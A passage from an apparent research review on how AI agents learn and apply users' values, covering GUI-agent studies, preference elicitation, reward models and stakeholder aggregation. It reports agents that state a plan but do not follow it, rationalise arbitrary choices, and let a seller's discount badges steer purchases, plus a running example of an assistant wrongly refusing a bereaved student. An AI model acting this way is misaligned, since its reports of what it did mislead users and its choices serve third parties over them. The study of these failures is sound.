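A budget with a few forced trade-offs seems better than independent sliders for a feed, though somebody should compare them. Neither would be enough for the email assistant, because a slider has one setting for all emergencies, however serious.

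### Agents given a value or a preference

Agents that act on websites have to apply a user's stated values when choosing what to click. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight, on copies of six websites. The instructions described a user with a value (such as tradition or frugality), a preference (such as vegan products or saving money), or neither. The researchers analysed 427 completed runs, of which 220 included a value, 152 a preference and 55 neither.

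Agents given a value usually began by working out what it could mean on the page. One agent given "tradition" looked for cafés that were family-owned or long established. Agents given a preference more often went straight to a matching control. When asked to save money on headphones, GPT-4o searched for "discount headphones", set a price filter and picked an item.

A value permits several actions because it does not specify which feature of the options should count. In a shop, universalism could mean choosing organic milk, milk from a local business or a product that lasts longer. These can conflict, since the local farm's milk may not be organic. To choose between them, the agent would need the user to state how much each consideration matters, and it would need to know the facts about each product.

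This latitude also lets an agent justify almost any choice. One agent reasoned that organic milk was innovative. Others stated a suitable plan but didn't follow it. Some said they would look for a family-owned café, then filtered for high ratings and took the first result.

Agents told to be frugal consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. When GPT-4o had a value to follow, it took an average of 2.6 steps on pages with promotional badges and 5.9 on pages without them. It also took this shortcut when it had a preference to follow, averaging 2.7 steps with badges and 5.1 without. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the difference. But if badges do have this effect, a seller can influence how an agent interprets its user's values.

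Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation may help, because runs that fitted the instruction took about 1.8 more steps than runs that contradicted it. The relationship is weaker than the paper reports, since it says alignment explains 13% of the variation in run length, but the figure calculated from its test statistic is about 3%.

Agents that received neither a value nor a preference tended to buy cheap or highly rated products. Leaving the instruction out therefore doesn't produce a neutral agent, although 55 runs is a small sample for 14 tasks and four agents. All four agents date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be harder to distract with a badge, but they would still have to decide how a broad value like universalism applies to a purchase like milk.

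Preferences were clearer, but agents could still misapply them. An agent looking for a vegan-friendly café relied on a review that mentioned vegetarian food. A preference is also irrelevant to most other tasks, since knowing that someone wants vegan milk does not help an agent choose their flight.

The designer therefore chooses between asking for a value, which carries over to new tasks but leaves room for misreading, and asking for a preference, which is exact but covers little. The email user could write "care about students in difficulty". This applies to requests nobody has thought of yet, but the assistant could follow it by granting the extension, refusing kindly or suggesting a counsellor. If the user instead wrote "grant a week after a death in the immediate family", the assistant could hardly misread the instruction, but it wouldn't cover a student whose partner is in hospital.

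It seems best for users to state a value and attach a few preferences as examples of what it means. Where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, as with spending limits, an exact rule should take priority. The assistant should ask the user when the examples conflict.

### What people write and what models do with it

People can express both values and preferences in written instructions. The effect of those instructions depends on whether a program applies the words literally or a model interprets them. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) describes both kinds of tool for filtering comments. One removed any comment that matched a user's rules, and its designers had to add synonym suggestions. The other passed the user's description to a language model.

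Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, examined instructions that Reddit users had written for chatbots. From an initial 115, they kept the 65 about finding or presenting information, excluding role-play and attempts to get around safety rules. Some set the format, such as a template for answers. Others told the model how to express uncertainty, when to show its reasoning or when to decline to answer. One user wanted Australian spelling, and another wanted short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to the rest. Most of these instructions are closer to preferences than to values, though users might write differently for an agent that acts on their behalf.

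To find out whether GPT-5 Chat followed the instructions, Clark and colleagues had a second model converse with it and flag apparent violations. The second model flagged 84.6% of the instructions at least once. Two experts then read the flagged conversations and agreed that 22.2% contained a real violation, while at least one expert saw a violation in 48.1%. These figures don't measure how often GPT-5 Chat follows instructions, because the second model was meant to provoke failures and sometimes did so unfairly. For instance, it prompted GPT-5 Chat to use American spellings word for word, then flagged them as violations of the rule to use Australian spelling.

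GPT-5 Chat often mishandled instructions that switched between modes, such as the rule about parentheses. It also prioritized the latest message over standing instructions. One user had asked for concise answers, but GPT-5 Chat wrote three paragraphs when the second model requested them. Following the later request is reasonable if the same person wrote both instructions. But an email assistant also reads messages from students, and a student's "please make an exception" should not override the user's rule just because it arrived later.

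Instructions can also lose their effect during a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) told models to favour one of two conflicting values, such as self-direction or security. Another model played a user who pushed for the same value or the opposite one for ten turns. When the instruction and the user conflicted, whichever matched the model's original leaning usually prevailed, and effects that looked successful early on often faded or reversed. The users were simulated, and the researchers measured values from the models' internal activity, which may not match the advice a person would receive. Still, a designer who checks only the first reply could miss this failure.

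People can also correct a profile that a system has written about them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. It lists interests it has inferred from a person's activity, and the person can edit the list, for example by removing "Reality TV" and adding "Painting". The system stores these edits separately from its own inferences and gives them priority, so a later inference cannot undo a correction. Interests are narrower than values, but the same design could store either.

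In a review, 393 users rated 88.5% of the listed interests as accurate. This figure doesn't measure how many interests the system missed or whether the list affects what people see. Meta's researchers therefore ran a randomized test in which they removed parts of the system one after another and measured how often a newly added interest brought a matching video the same day. The rate fell by 8.7 percentage points without the ranking boost for new interests, by 11.1 without reserved places near the top, and by 13.7 without a dedicated search for matching videos.

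The search matters because ranking can only reorder what the system has already found. In the feed study, for example, the sliders could not bring up posts expressing achievement if Twitter had not selected any.

### Checks before release

Before releasing one of these interfaces, a team should show people what a setting does. For a feed, it can show which posts enter or leave the top 20 when the user moves a slider. For the email assistant, it can rerun a set of old requests and show only the replies that change. In *Botender* (2025), members of six online communities wrote instructions for their own bots and saved more than 800 test cases for those instructions. One group wanted greetings that were fabulous and fun but also sad, because their band plays sad country songs. It is easier to judge a sample greeting than to predict from such an instruction what the bot will write.

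The team should then test whether people can predict the consequences of their settings without seeing them. After choosing their settings, users could say which of 20 requests the assistant will grant. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. The requests should all involve a conflict between values, because routine ones would make users' predictions look better than they are.

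The team should ask users both what they expect the assistant to do and what they want it to do. If a user expects an extension but gets a refusal, they have misunderstood the setting, and the interface needs work. If they correctly expect a refusal but don't want one, they need to change the setting. If no setting gives the result they want, the interface is missing something, such as a way to say how serious an emergency must be. The team should also repeat some of the requests late in a long conversation, because the effects faded in the tests by Liscio and colleagues.

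People also need to be able to revise their settings, partly because the values they report can depend on what they have just been doing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot for up to ten minutes. Their reported priorities shifted temporarily towards values that concern the self, although the chatbot's instructions mentioned no values and prohibited recommendations. Someone who sets up an agent right after such a conversation may choose differently the next day, so the interface could ask them to confirm their settings later.

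Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recommend letting people revisit their settings at any time and adding a button to mark posts that fit their values. Most people will probably forget what they set, but a system that gives their edits lasting priority will keep applying them. Showing the date and original wording of each setting would help. If an agent acts on other people, the interface should also list what the agent did under the old setting, because changing the rule doesn't undo a refusal a student has already received.

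## Learning values from conversation, comparisons and corrections

To write good instructions in advance, the email user would have to anticipate cases like the bereaved student's. An agent can do some of this work by interviewing the user before it starts, asking them to choose between possible behaviours, and learning from their corrections once it is working.

### Why people can't state their values on demand

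People sometimes have a clear preference but describe it badly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people which email addresses a website should accept. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. They had probably written down the endings that came to mind, without meaning to exclude universities.

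In other cases, people do not yet have a preference to describe. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on psychological research suggesting that people construct their preferences when they face an unfamiliar choice. The email user may have done this when reading the refusal.

A good example is enough to help someone who forgot to mention .edu, but a person who is still making up their mind needs time to think, and the questions may influence what they decide. Consumer research cited in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* found that people report preferences more accurately after reflecting on them and when the decisions they face are realistic.

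Models can usually act on people's preferences once they are stated. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested how well assistants adapt summaries to a user's unstated wishes. Success rates often approached 100% when users volunteered comments, but were far lower when users only answered questions. Real users rarely volunteer that much, so the agent has to ask.

### Interviews by a language model

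Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model interviews the user, choosing each question in light of the earlier answers, and a model then reads the transcript to predict what the user would decide in new cases. They tried three kinds of question:

- invented examples, such as "Are you interested in the following article?"
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread to feed a starving child
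- open questions, such as what the user does in their free time and why

The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles people want to read, when stealing bread is acceptable, and which email addresses are valid. Participants spent up to five minutes being interviewed by GPT-4, labelling existing examples or writing a paragraph about their preferences. They then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model had given to each person's answer. Each combination of method and topic had 20 to 30 participants.

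The interviews did better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also counted speed of learning. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every subject, although the difference on stealing bread was not statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. This is decent evidence that asking questions helps, but the advantage was uneven, and the study used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

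Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated users, invented characters played by GPT-4. The simulated users matched real people fairly well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions, so a team shouldn't rely on them to test an interview about values.

Later work has focused on training models to ask better questions instead of only prompting them to ask. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to start with broad questions and move on to details. For the email assistant, that would mean asking what the user wants from a deadline policy before asking about hospital visits, because the first answer determines which details matter.

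An interview can also change people's answers. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the judgements of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no difference. But in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people who talked with a chatbot temporarily shifted by .37 to .51 standard deviations, compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text. Participants' ratings of the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted, so asking them whether it had influenced them would probably not have revealed the shift.

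The two results may be compatible. GATE's model mostly asked questions, while the chatbots discussed considerations on both sides, which gives a model more chances to emphasize some over others. A study with 20 to 30 people per group could also easily miss a shift of that size. An agent that will act for months should summarize the interview in a short description, show it to the user, and ask again a day or two later whether it is right.

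### A dialogue that suggests reasons

Blair and colleagues' system goes further than GATE by suggesting what the user's reasons might be. The user names a value, such as respect, sees a few behaviours chosen to differ from one another, and explains why each one is or isn't respectful. A language model then guesses which features of the behaviour the user is relying on and proposes others to consider. If this changes the user's mind, they go through the examples again.

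After that, the system asks about the cases it is least sure of. If the model gives a probability *p* that the user would call a behaviour respectful and *q* that they would not, then

uncertainty = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

A case with probabilities of .55 and .45 has an uncertainty of .9, and one with .95 and .05 has an uncertainty of .1. The system is designed to keep asking about the most uncertain case until every case is below a chosen uncertainty threshold. But in the studies, Blair and colleagues allowed only one round of each stage to save time, so they did not really test this stopping rule.

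In the first study, 21 people judged whether a computer character picking apples among its neighbours' orchards behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The comparison system was given the same kinds of examples with the users' explanations, but no dialogue about reasons. The last two columns show a separate model for each person, trained on 30 labelled cases, and a shared model trained on everyone's labels.

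| Accuracy | Reflective dialogue | Explanations only | Individual models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful apple picking | 68% | 59% | 59% | 48% |
| Self-driving car | 65% | 53% | 79% | 77% |

The dialogue helped in both studies, although the second result is borderline significant (p = .05). The shared model did no better than guessing on respect because people meant different things by the word. One participant cared only about whether the character stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven criteria.

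For the car, plain labels worked better than conversation and took less time. Participants labeled 50 crashes in about 12 minutes, so 30 labels would take about 7 minutes, compared with more than 18 for the dialogue. The models trained on labels had the advantage of a numerical description of each crash, and an individual model that worked from pictures reached only 67%. Still, a designer should try simple labels first when the relevant features are known and people mostly agree.

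The dialogue may also have made people easier to predict. Participants labelled the test cases after talking to the system, and several had revised their idea of respect because of the criteria it suggested. If the system suggests that collecting litter first is respectful and the participant agrees, it will predict the next label correctly, but partly because it influenced that label. Asking people to label half of the cases before the dialogue would show how much of the nine-point gain comes from this influence.

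The suggestions are still legitimate, since someone who had never thought about litter may be glad to have it raised. But a suggestion should come after the user's own explanation, and the system should record whether the user or the model introduced each criterion.

### Choosing between two behaviours

Comparisons require less from people, since anyone can say which of two replies they prefer without explaining why. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. Ten choices can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 sets of priorities, which is only enough for two possible settings for each of ten values.

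Wilde and colleagues let people use a slider to show how much they prefer one robot's path to another's, and found in two user studies that robots learned better this way. People use sliders differently, so the method also estimates how strong a person's preference has to be before they move the slider all the way. This matters for people like the VAPT participant who thought Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale.

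A program can also choose its questions more carefully. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, skip pairs in which one option is better in every respect, since everyone would choose it. They tested this only on synthetic preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that carries coffee and asks about whatever its instructions leave open, such as how far to stay from a laptop. In its user study, some participants read an explanation naming the missing feature before they chose. The explanation should make the questions easier to understand, but it might also make people exaggerate how much they care about that feature.

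To turn choices into a reward function, a program needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is logistic:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability that the person chooses A is .5, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. The program looks for the rewards that make the person's actual choices most probable. Bhat and colleagues' robot used the same kind of formula to learn students' priorities.

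Deciding what the score should include is difficult. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a preprint revised in April 2026. In their game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose it starts five moves from the goal, and a person compares two three-move paths. Path A collects two coins but ends eight moves from the goal, while Path B collects no coins but ends two moves away.

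The most common assumption is that people compare paths by the sum of the points within each one, called the partial return. Path A scores −3 + 2 = −1 and path B scores −3, so under this assumption people would choose A with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or .88. But a sensible person may well choose B because it ends near the goal.

Suppose the program has to infer whether a coin is worth +1 or −1 to the person. If coins are worth +1, the probability of choosing B is .12. If they are worth −1, path A scores −5 and the probability of choosing B is .88. A single choice of B therefore makes the person look about seven times as likely to dislike coins as to like them, even though the person was thinking about the goal.

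The alternative is to score each path by its regret, which is how much it loses compared with the best possible decisions. From the start, the best total is 50 − 5 = 45. Path B still allows a total of −3 + 48 = 45, so its regret is 0. Path A allows −1 + 42 = 41, so its regret is 4. If people choose by regret, they pick B with a probability of .98, and their choices give the program no evidence that they dislike coins.

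The two assumptions give the same result when a model writes a single reply to a single prompt, which is the usual setup for training language models. Their results differ for agents that take many steps. For example, an assistant that grants an extension without reading the request may turn out to be right. A user who judges the outcome will then rate the assistant higher than one who judges the decision.

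### Training people to give the answers an algorithm expects

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues responded to this mismatch by trying to change people's answers, whereas researchers usually look for a better preference model. They taught participants the game's point values, then steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and did not steer a third.

| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
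|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training them in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The first change is only a demonstration, because designers of real systems don't have the point values to show. Rewording the question is much easier. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to think of partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With either new question, the program learned a reward function that led to near-optimal play more often than with the neutral one.

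But the effects of wording are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path was likely to lead. The answers shifted significantly towards the regret model, which wasn't the intended one. The groups were also tiny, and the tests seem to count each person's dozens of choices as separate evidence, so the results are probably less significant than reported.

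One could object that this approach changes people to suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to alter anyone's reward function, only how people use it to answer. On this view, the new question is a clarification. Similarly, a survey that asks "How often do you exercise?" gets better answers if it specifies a typical week, without changing how often people exercise.

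This argument works for the game, where the researchers had taught everyone what coins and goals were worth. It is weaker for values, because people who construct a preference while answering have no fixed reward function that the new question could leave unchanged. If an interface asks the email user which reply has the better immediate outcome, they may choose to grant the extension because the student will be relieved. If it asks which reply shows better judgement, they may think of fairness to the other students and refuse. They could then come to believe whichever answer they gave.

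Training people to follow the model an algorithm assumes doesn't guarantee a better result, either. Participants trained to use partial return followed it more closely, but the program learned worse reward functions from their choices than from those of the untrained group. In the experiment with two games, untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. When the model that people naturally follow is workable, it seems better to change the algorithm than to train the people.

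Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a more attractive option for the future: asking people several questions and letting the program learn from the differences between their answers. A question about partial return would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and one about regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. The email user could likewise say which outcome they prefer and which decision they would defend. Showing them the replies that follow from their answers would help to tell whether the questions clarified their preferences or distorted them, since people who reject the replies were probably answering a question they didn't mean to answer.

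### Accepting, rejecting and editing

Once an agent is at work, the user can react to what it proposes. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a person commands three robot scouts crossing a dangerous map. The commander's priorities are set as percentages for saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The scouts don't know the percentages. In each round, every scout proposes a move and explains it, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal. If the commander rejects one, the scout revises its estimate of the percentages and acts on the new estimate without asking again.

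The scouts learn from each response in two ways. First, they infer priorities from the answers. For example, if the commander rejects a detour to collect gold, time is probably more important than resources. Second, they assume that the commander is trying to teach them, so they consider why the commander gave this combination of answers rather than one of the seven others possible. This lets them learn from few responses. They inferred people's priorities during the game, which took about 18 rounds of feedback on average.

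The assumption that people choose their feedback to teach the system is reasonable in a game where the commander has little else to do. An email user who approves 20 drafts before lunch isn't choosing each click to inform the assistant, and an assistant built on that assumption will infer too much from the clicks. Bhat and colleagues' robot had a related problem with people who simply trusted it.

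Yuan and colleagues gave three groups of commanders different kinds of explanation. They measured how well the scouts inferred the commanders' priorities, how well the commanders thought the scouts had done so, and how much the commanders trusted them. Some explanations that helped commanders work with the scouts did not make them feel better understood, so a team that kept only the explanations users liked might discard some that help the agent learn. The experiment assigned the commanders their priorities, so they always knew exactly what they wanted. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach to household chores, where the robot has to consider what is physically possible as well as what people prefer.

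Agents that use software can let people edit a whole plan before anything happens. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the study of 248 people mentioned earlier, tested this with an agent for flights and payments. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan in steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps. Some could approve each action as it came up, comment on it or replace it with their own. Some could do both, and some could do neither.

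Involving people helped fix flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out, but did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent. In the study by He and colleagues, trust counted as well placed if a person trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. The researchers think plausible plans misled people. Taking part also increased people's mental effort and reduced their confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks users' edits made the plan worse.

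This study leaves unclear whether approval is most useful when the stakes are high. All three high-risk tasks, such as repaying a credit card, came with flawed plans, while all three low-risk tasks, such as setting an alarm, came with correct ones. If people's involvement helped more with the high-risk tasks, the reason could be the risk or the flaws in the plans.

The tasks also had correct answers, so the edits mainly fixed mistakes in how the agent planned to do them. A plan can have no such mistakes and still hide a conflict of values. The email user would approve "Check each request against the user's deadline policy and reply politely", and so would also approve the refusal, which the plan doesn't mention. Approval is evidence about users' values only if the plan shows the cases where those values conflict, for example "This would refuse a student with a family emergency".

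### Corrections after the fact

Users also correct agents when nobody has designed a way for them to do it. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and Xiao, 2024) studied people who considered some of their AI companions' remarks discriminatory, using 77 social media posts and interviews with 20 experienced users. Many users thought of the companion as a friend or partner and tried to change its views much as they might a person's. Fan and colleagues identified seven strategies, including gentle persuasion and anger.

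This shows that people will work to correct an agent they care about, but the participants were experienced and committed, and a less patient user might delete the app. It doesn't show how often corrections succeed or how long they last. In simulations by Liscio and colleagues, the effects of attempts to steer a model's values often faded within ten turns.

A user's anger clearly shows that something went wrong but gives little information about what. If the email user writes "How could you refuse her?", the assistant might conclude that it should grant every extension, grant them after a death in the family, or refuse more gently. An edited draft is also ambiguous, because the user may have deleted a sentence about rules for reasons of style or principle. In either case, the assistant should ask one short question ("Should I grant requests like this from now on?"), then save the answer where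 the user can see and change it.

### When to ask and when to infer

All the methods so far take the user's time, so an agent needs a way to decide whether a question is worth asking. In *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration*, Metzger (2026) includes clarity about when an agent must consult a person among the criteria for alignment from HCI research. Li and colleagues' formal version of the problem weighs the user's effort against the errors that remain after the questions. This suggests that, for a single decision, the agent should ask if acting on its best guess is expected to do more harm than interrupting the user.

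expected cost of a guess = probability that it is wrong × cost if it is wrong

Suppose a student asks for an extension because their partner is in hospital. The assistant estimates a 20% chance that the user would grant it. Wrongly refusing is as bad as losing 50 minutes of the user's time, wrongly granting the extension is as bad as losing 5, and asking the user is as bad as losing 2.

| Action | Expected cost |
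|---|---|
| Refuse | .2 × 50 = 10 |
| Grant | .8 × 5 = 4 |
| Ask | 2 |

The assistant should ask, although it is fairly confident that the user would refuse. If it couldn't ask, it should grant the extension, because wrongly refusing does much more harm than wrongly granting. With these numbers, asking is best whenever the chance that the user would grant the request is between 4% and 60%. For a student who wants an extra week because of a holiday, the chance might be 2% and the harm of a wrong refusal might be only 10. Refusing then has an expected harm of .2, so asking would waste the user's time.

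Asking is slightly less attractive if the user answers carelessly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the expected loss from asking about the hospital case rises from 2 to 3.4, still below 4. Asking is more attractive early on, when one answer may settle many later requests, and when the assistant can save its questions for the evening.

How welcome a question is also depends on the subject and the person. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), people mostly preferred a direct answer to a follow-up question, but they were more open to questions when they had asked for advice or described a dilemma. Values are also likely to conflict in those situations. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that reactions to being asked varied more between people than between tasks, so it seems sensible to let users set how often an agent may interrupt them. It then followed three people over three days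 of use, which is too few to show how these reactions develop.

The rule depends heavily on the agent's estimate of its uncertainty. The original email assistant had seen the user refuse every such request, so it might have estimated only a 2% chance that the user would grant the bereaved student an extension. Refusing would then have an expected cost of .02 × 50 = 1, which is less than the cost of a question, so the assistant would refuse without asking. To catch this, the assistant should ask about a few of the cases it considers settled. If the user would have granted more than 4% of the requests that it rated below 4%, its estimates are too confident. The assistant should also ask the first time a new kind of serious case comes up, whatever the formula gives.

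Unnecessary questions and wrong refusals also burden different people. Every question interrupts the user, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the student. A developer who sets the numbers from user complaints will hear a lot about unnecessary questions and almost nothing about refusals, so the assistant will ask too little. Students should therefore help set the 50 in the example.

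## Combining the reports of many stakeholders

If students help to decide how much a wrong refusal matters, their answers will sometimes conflict with those of the teachers who use the assistant. The usual way to combine their answers is to average them, but an average can hide that the agent serves one group badly.

In an invented case, 60 teachers use an email assistant and 40 students receive its replies. All 100 people rate two versions of the assistant from 1 to 5 on how well each acts on what matters to them.

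| | 60 teachers | 40 students | Mean of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.30 |
| Version B | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.28 |

Version A has the higher mean, (60 × 4.5 + 40 × 1.5) / 100 = 3.30, but students rate it near the bottom of the scale. Its lead also depends on recruitment. A leads only if teachers make up more than about 59.3% of the sample, so B would lead in a study with 59 teachers and 41 students.

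### What to report besides the mean

A researcher should report each group's size, its mean rating, and the share of its members who rated below the midpoint. The share matters because a group's mean can also hide disagreement within the group. The students' mean of 3.1 for version B, for example, could come from 20 students who rate it 5 and 20 whose ratings average 1.2.

A small group's average rating also needs a margin of error. If the students' ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin is about ±.31 for all 40 students and ±.62 for a subgroup of 10.

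Comparing the versions within each group is safer than comparing the groups with each other. Students can't answer several of the PVAS items, so the two groups may have filled in different questionnaires, and a 3 from a teacher may not mean the same as a 3 from a student. Replacing A with B lowers teachers' scores by 1.1 points and raises students' by 1.6, and both figures hold even if the questionnaires don't match. Weighing the loss against the gain is harder, partly because a teacher who dislikes B may spend a few more minutes on email, while a student who dislikes A may have lost an extension.

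One rule is to choose the version whose least satisfied group rates it highest, which is B. But this rule would prefer a version that everyone rates 3.1 to one that teachers rate 4.5 and students 3.0. A more moderate rule is to reject any version that some group rates below a floor, such as 3, and choose the version with the highest mean among the rest. The team should set the floor before it sees the ratings. With only 40 students, it couldn't be confident that B's 3.1 is really above a floor of 3.

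### Moral graphs

These ratings compare existing versions of the agent. A team could instead combine people's values first and build the agent from the result. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues against averaging at this stage too, because people's values depend on their circumstances and change as they learn, and an average captures neither. The paper proposes moral graph elicitation, which records the values that people consider wiser in particular situations.

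First, a language model interviews each participant. In the trial, participants picked one of three questions that a chatbot might get from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about a choice they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. These interviews had to produce something that strangers could judge, unlike those in the previous section, which were meant to predict one person's decisions.

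The model then writes a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to when acting on the value. The list distinguishes values that share a name. For example, "honesty" can mean watching how strong the evidence is, noticing how the listener might misunderstand, or checking that the words feel true to oneself, and each gets its own card. If an existing card seems to express the same value, the participant sees that card and says how well it fits.

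Next, GPT-4 writes stories about invented people who used to act on one card and now act on another. Each participant reads three stories and votes on whether the person in each became wiser, with "not sure" as an option. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one there. This could be because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else.

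Finally, a program draws the graph, in which each card is a point and an arrow runs from one card to another if a majority judged the second one wiser in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues found the leading cards with PageRank, which passes support along the arrows. Suppose one teacher judges "make exceptions for emergencies" wiser than "treat every request alike", and another judges "ask what the student needs" wiser than "make exceptions for emergencies". A simple count would tie the two winning cards at one vote each. PageRank ranks "ask what the student needs" higher because it also receives the support for "make exceptions for emergencies".

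Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people who matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to their first report on it, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows, and the votes formed only one small cycle.

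That is impressive agreement on subjects like abortion, but it rests on few votes. If 500 people each judged three stories, there were about 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. GPT-4 also wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A researcher could check this by showing half of the participants the same two cards with the story reversed, so that the person in it gives up the supposedly wiser value. If many approve of that change too, the votes reflect the storytelling more than the values.

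Klingefjord and colleagues also claim that expertise rises to the top of the graph. In the 60 conversations where someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As the program added more votes, this card rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a simple count. This property is attractive because it could help a well-informed minority, but the evidence for it is one card, which came from 22% of those 60 conversations, or about 13 people.

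### Feeling represented and being represented

According to the paper's abstract, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Both figures should be interpreted with some caution.

The first probably comes from a survey question, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Someone who says yes is satisfied with the interview and their own votes, but they could give the same answer even if the program had then discarded both.

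The paper describes the second figure, 89%, in three ways. In the abstract, it is the share of participants who thought the graph was fair. In the main text, participants saw their own card between two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their card was in a fair position. In an appendix, it is how often people whose card lost endorsed the winning card over their own. The main text gives the most detail, so it is probably the best guide to what happened. Agreeing that a card has a fair position is a weaker judgement than the other two, because participants could accept their card's position without preferring the winning card, and they judged it without seeing the other 82 cards.

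One participant's interview shows how a person's sense of being represented could differ from whether they are. The participant first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. GPT-4 asked about their own life, and they described once thinking they were pregnant and how their faith had matured since. Their card was placed in a part of the graph about religion. Under the winning card there, ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience, but the card doesn't include the instruction to tell her not to have an abortion.

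Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a success because the process found the personal value behind an ideological statement. That may be right for people who repeat slogans they have not thought about. But for someone who reached a firm moral conclusion after long reflection, the process has replaced their view with one that other people find easier to accept. They may feel listened to even though they lost on the point they cared about most.

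Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph for the paper, and they acknowledge that full legitimacy would also depend on what people think of such a model's behaviour. To test whether a model represents people, a researcher could ask participants at the start to choose between replies to ten new questions on which the cards conflict. After training a model on the pooled values, the researcher would count how often it gives the reply each person chose and compare that count with how represented the person feels. If people whose choices the model matches three times out of ten feel as well represented as those it matches nine times out of ten, the feeling is poor evidence that the model represents them.

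A control group would help explain why participants feel represented. Half of them could see a result built from their own panel's answers, and the other half could see one built from another panel's. Researchers would then explain the setup to everyone. If 89% of the first group and 85% of the second felt represented, only four percentage points would come from having influenced the result, and the rest might come from something else, such as a patient interviewer.

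The researcher should also break the answers down by group. If 11 per cent of 500 people feel left out, those 55 people may be scattered across the sample, with most people in every group satisfied. But if they all belong to one religious minority with 60 members in the sample, nearly the whole minority feels left out.

### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave stakeholders more direct control over an algorithm's decisions. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. The nonprofit's staff decided where each donation went, and 20% of the recipient organizations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food may not reach the people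 who need it most.

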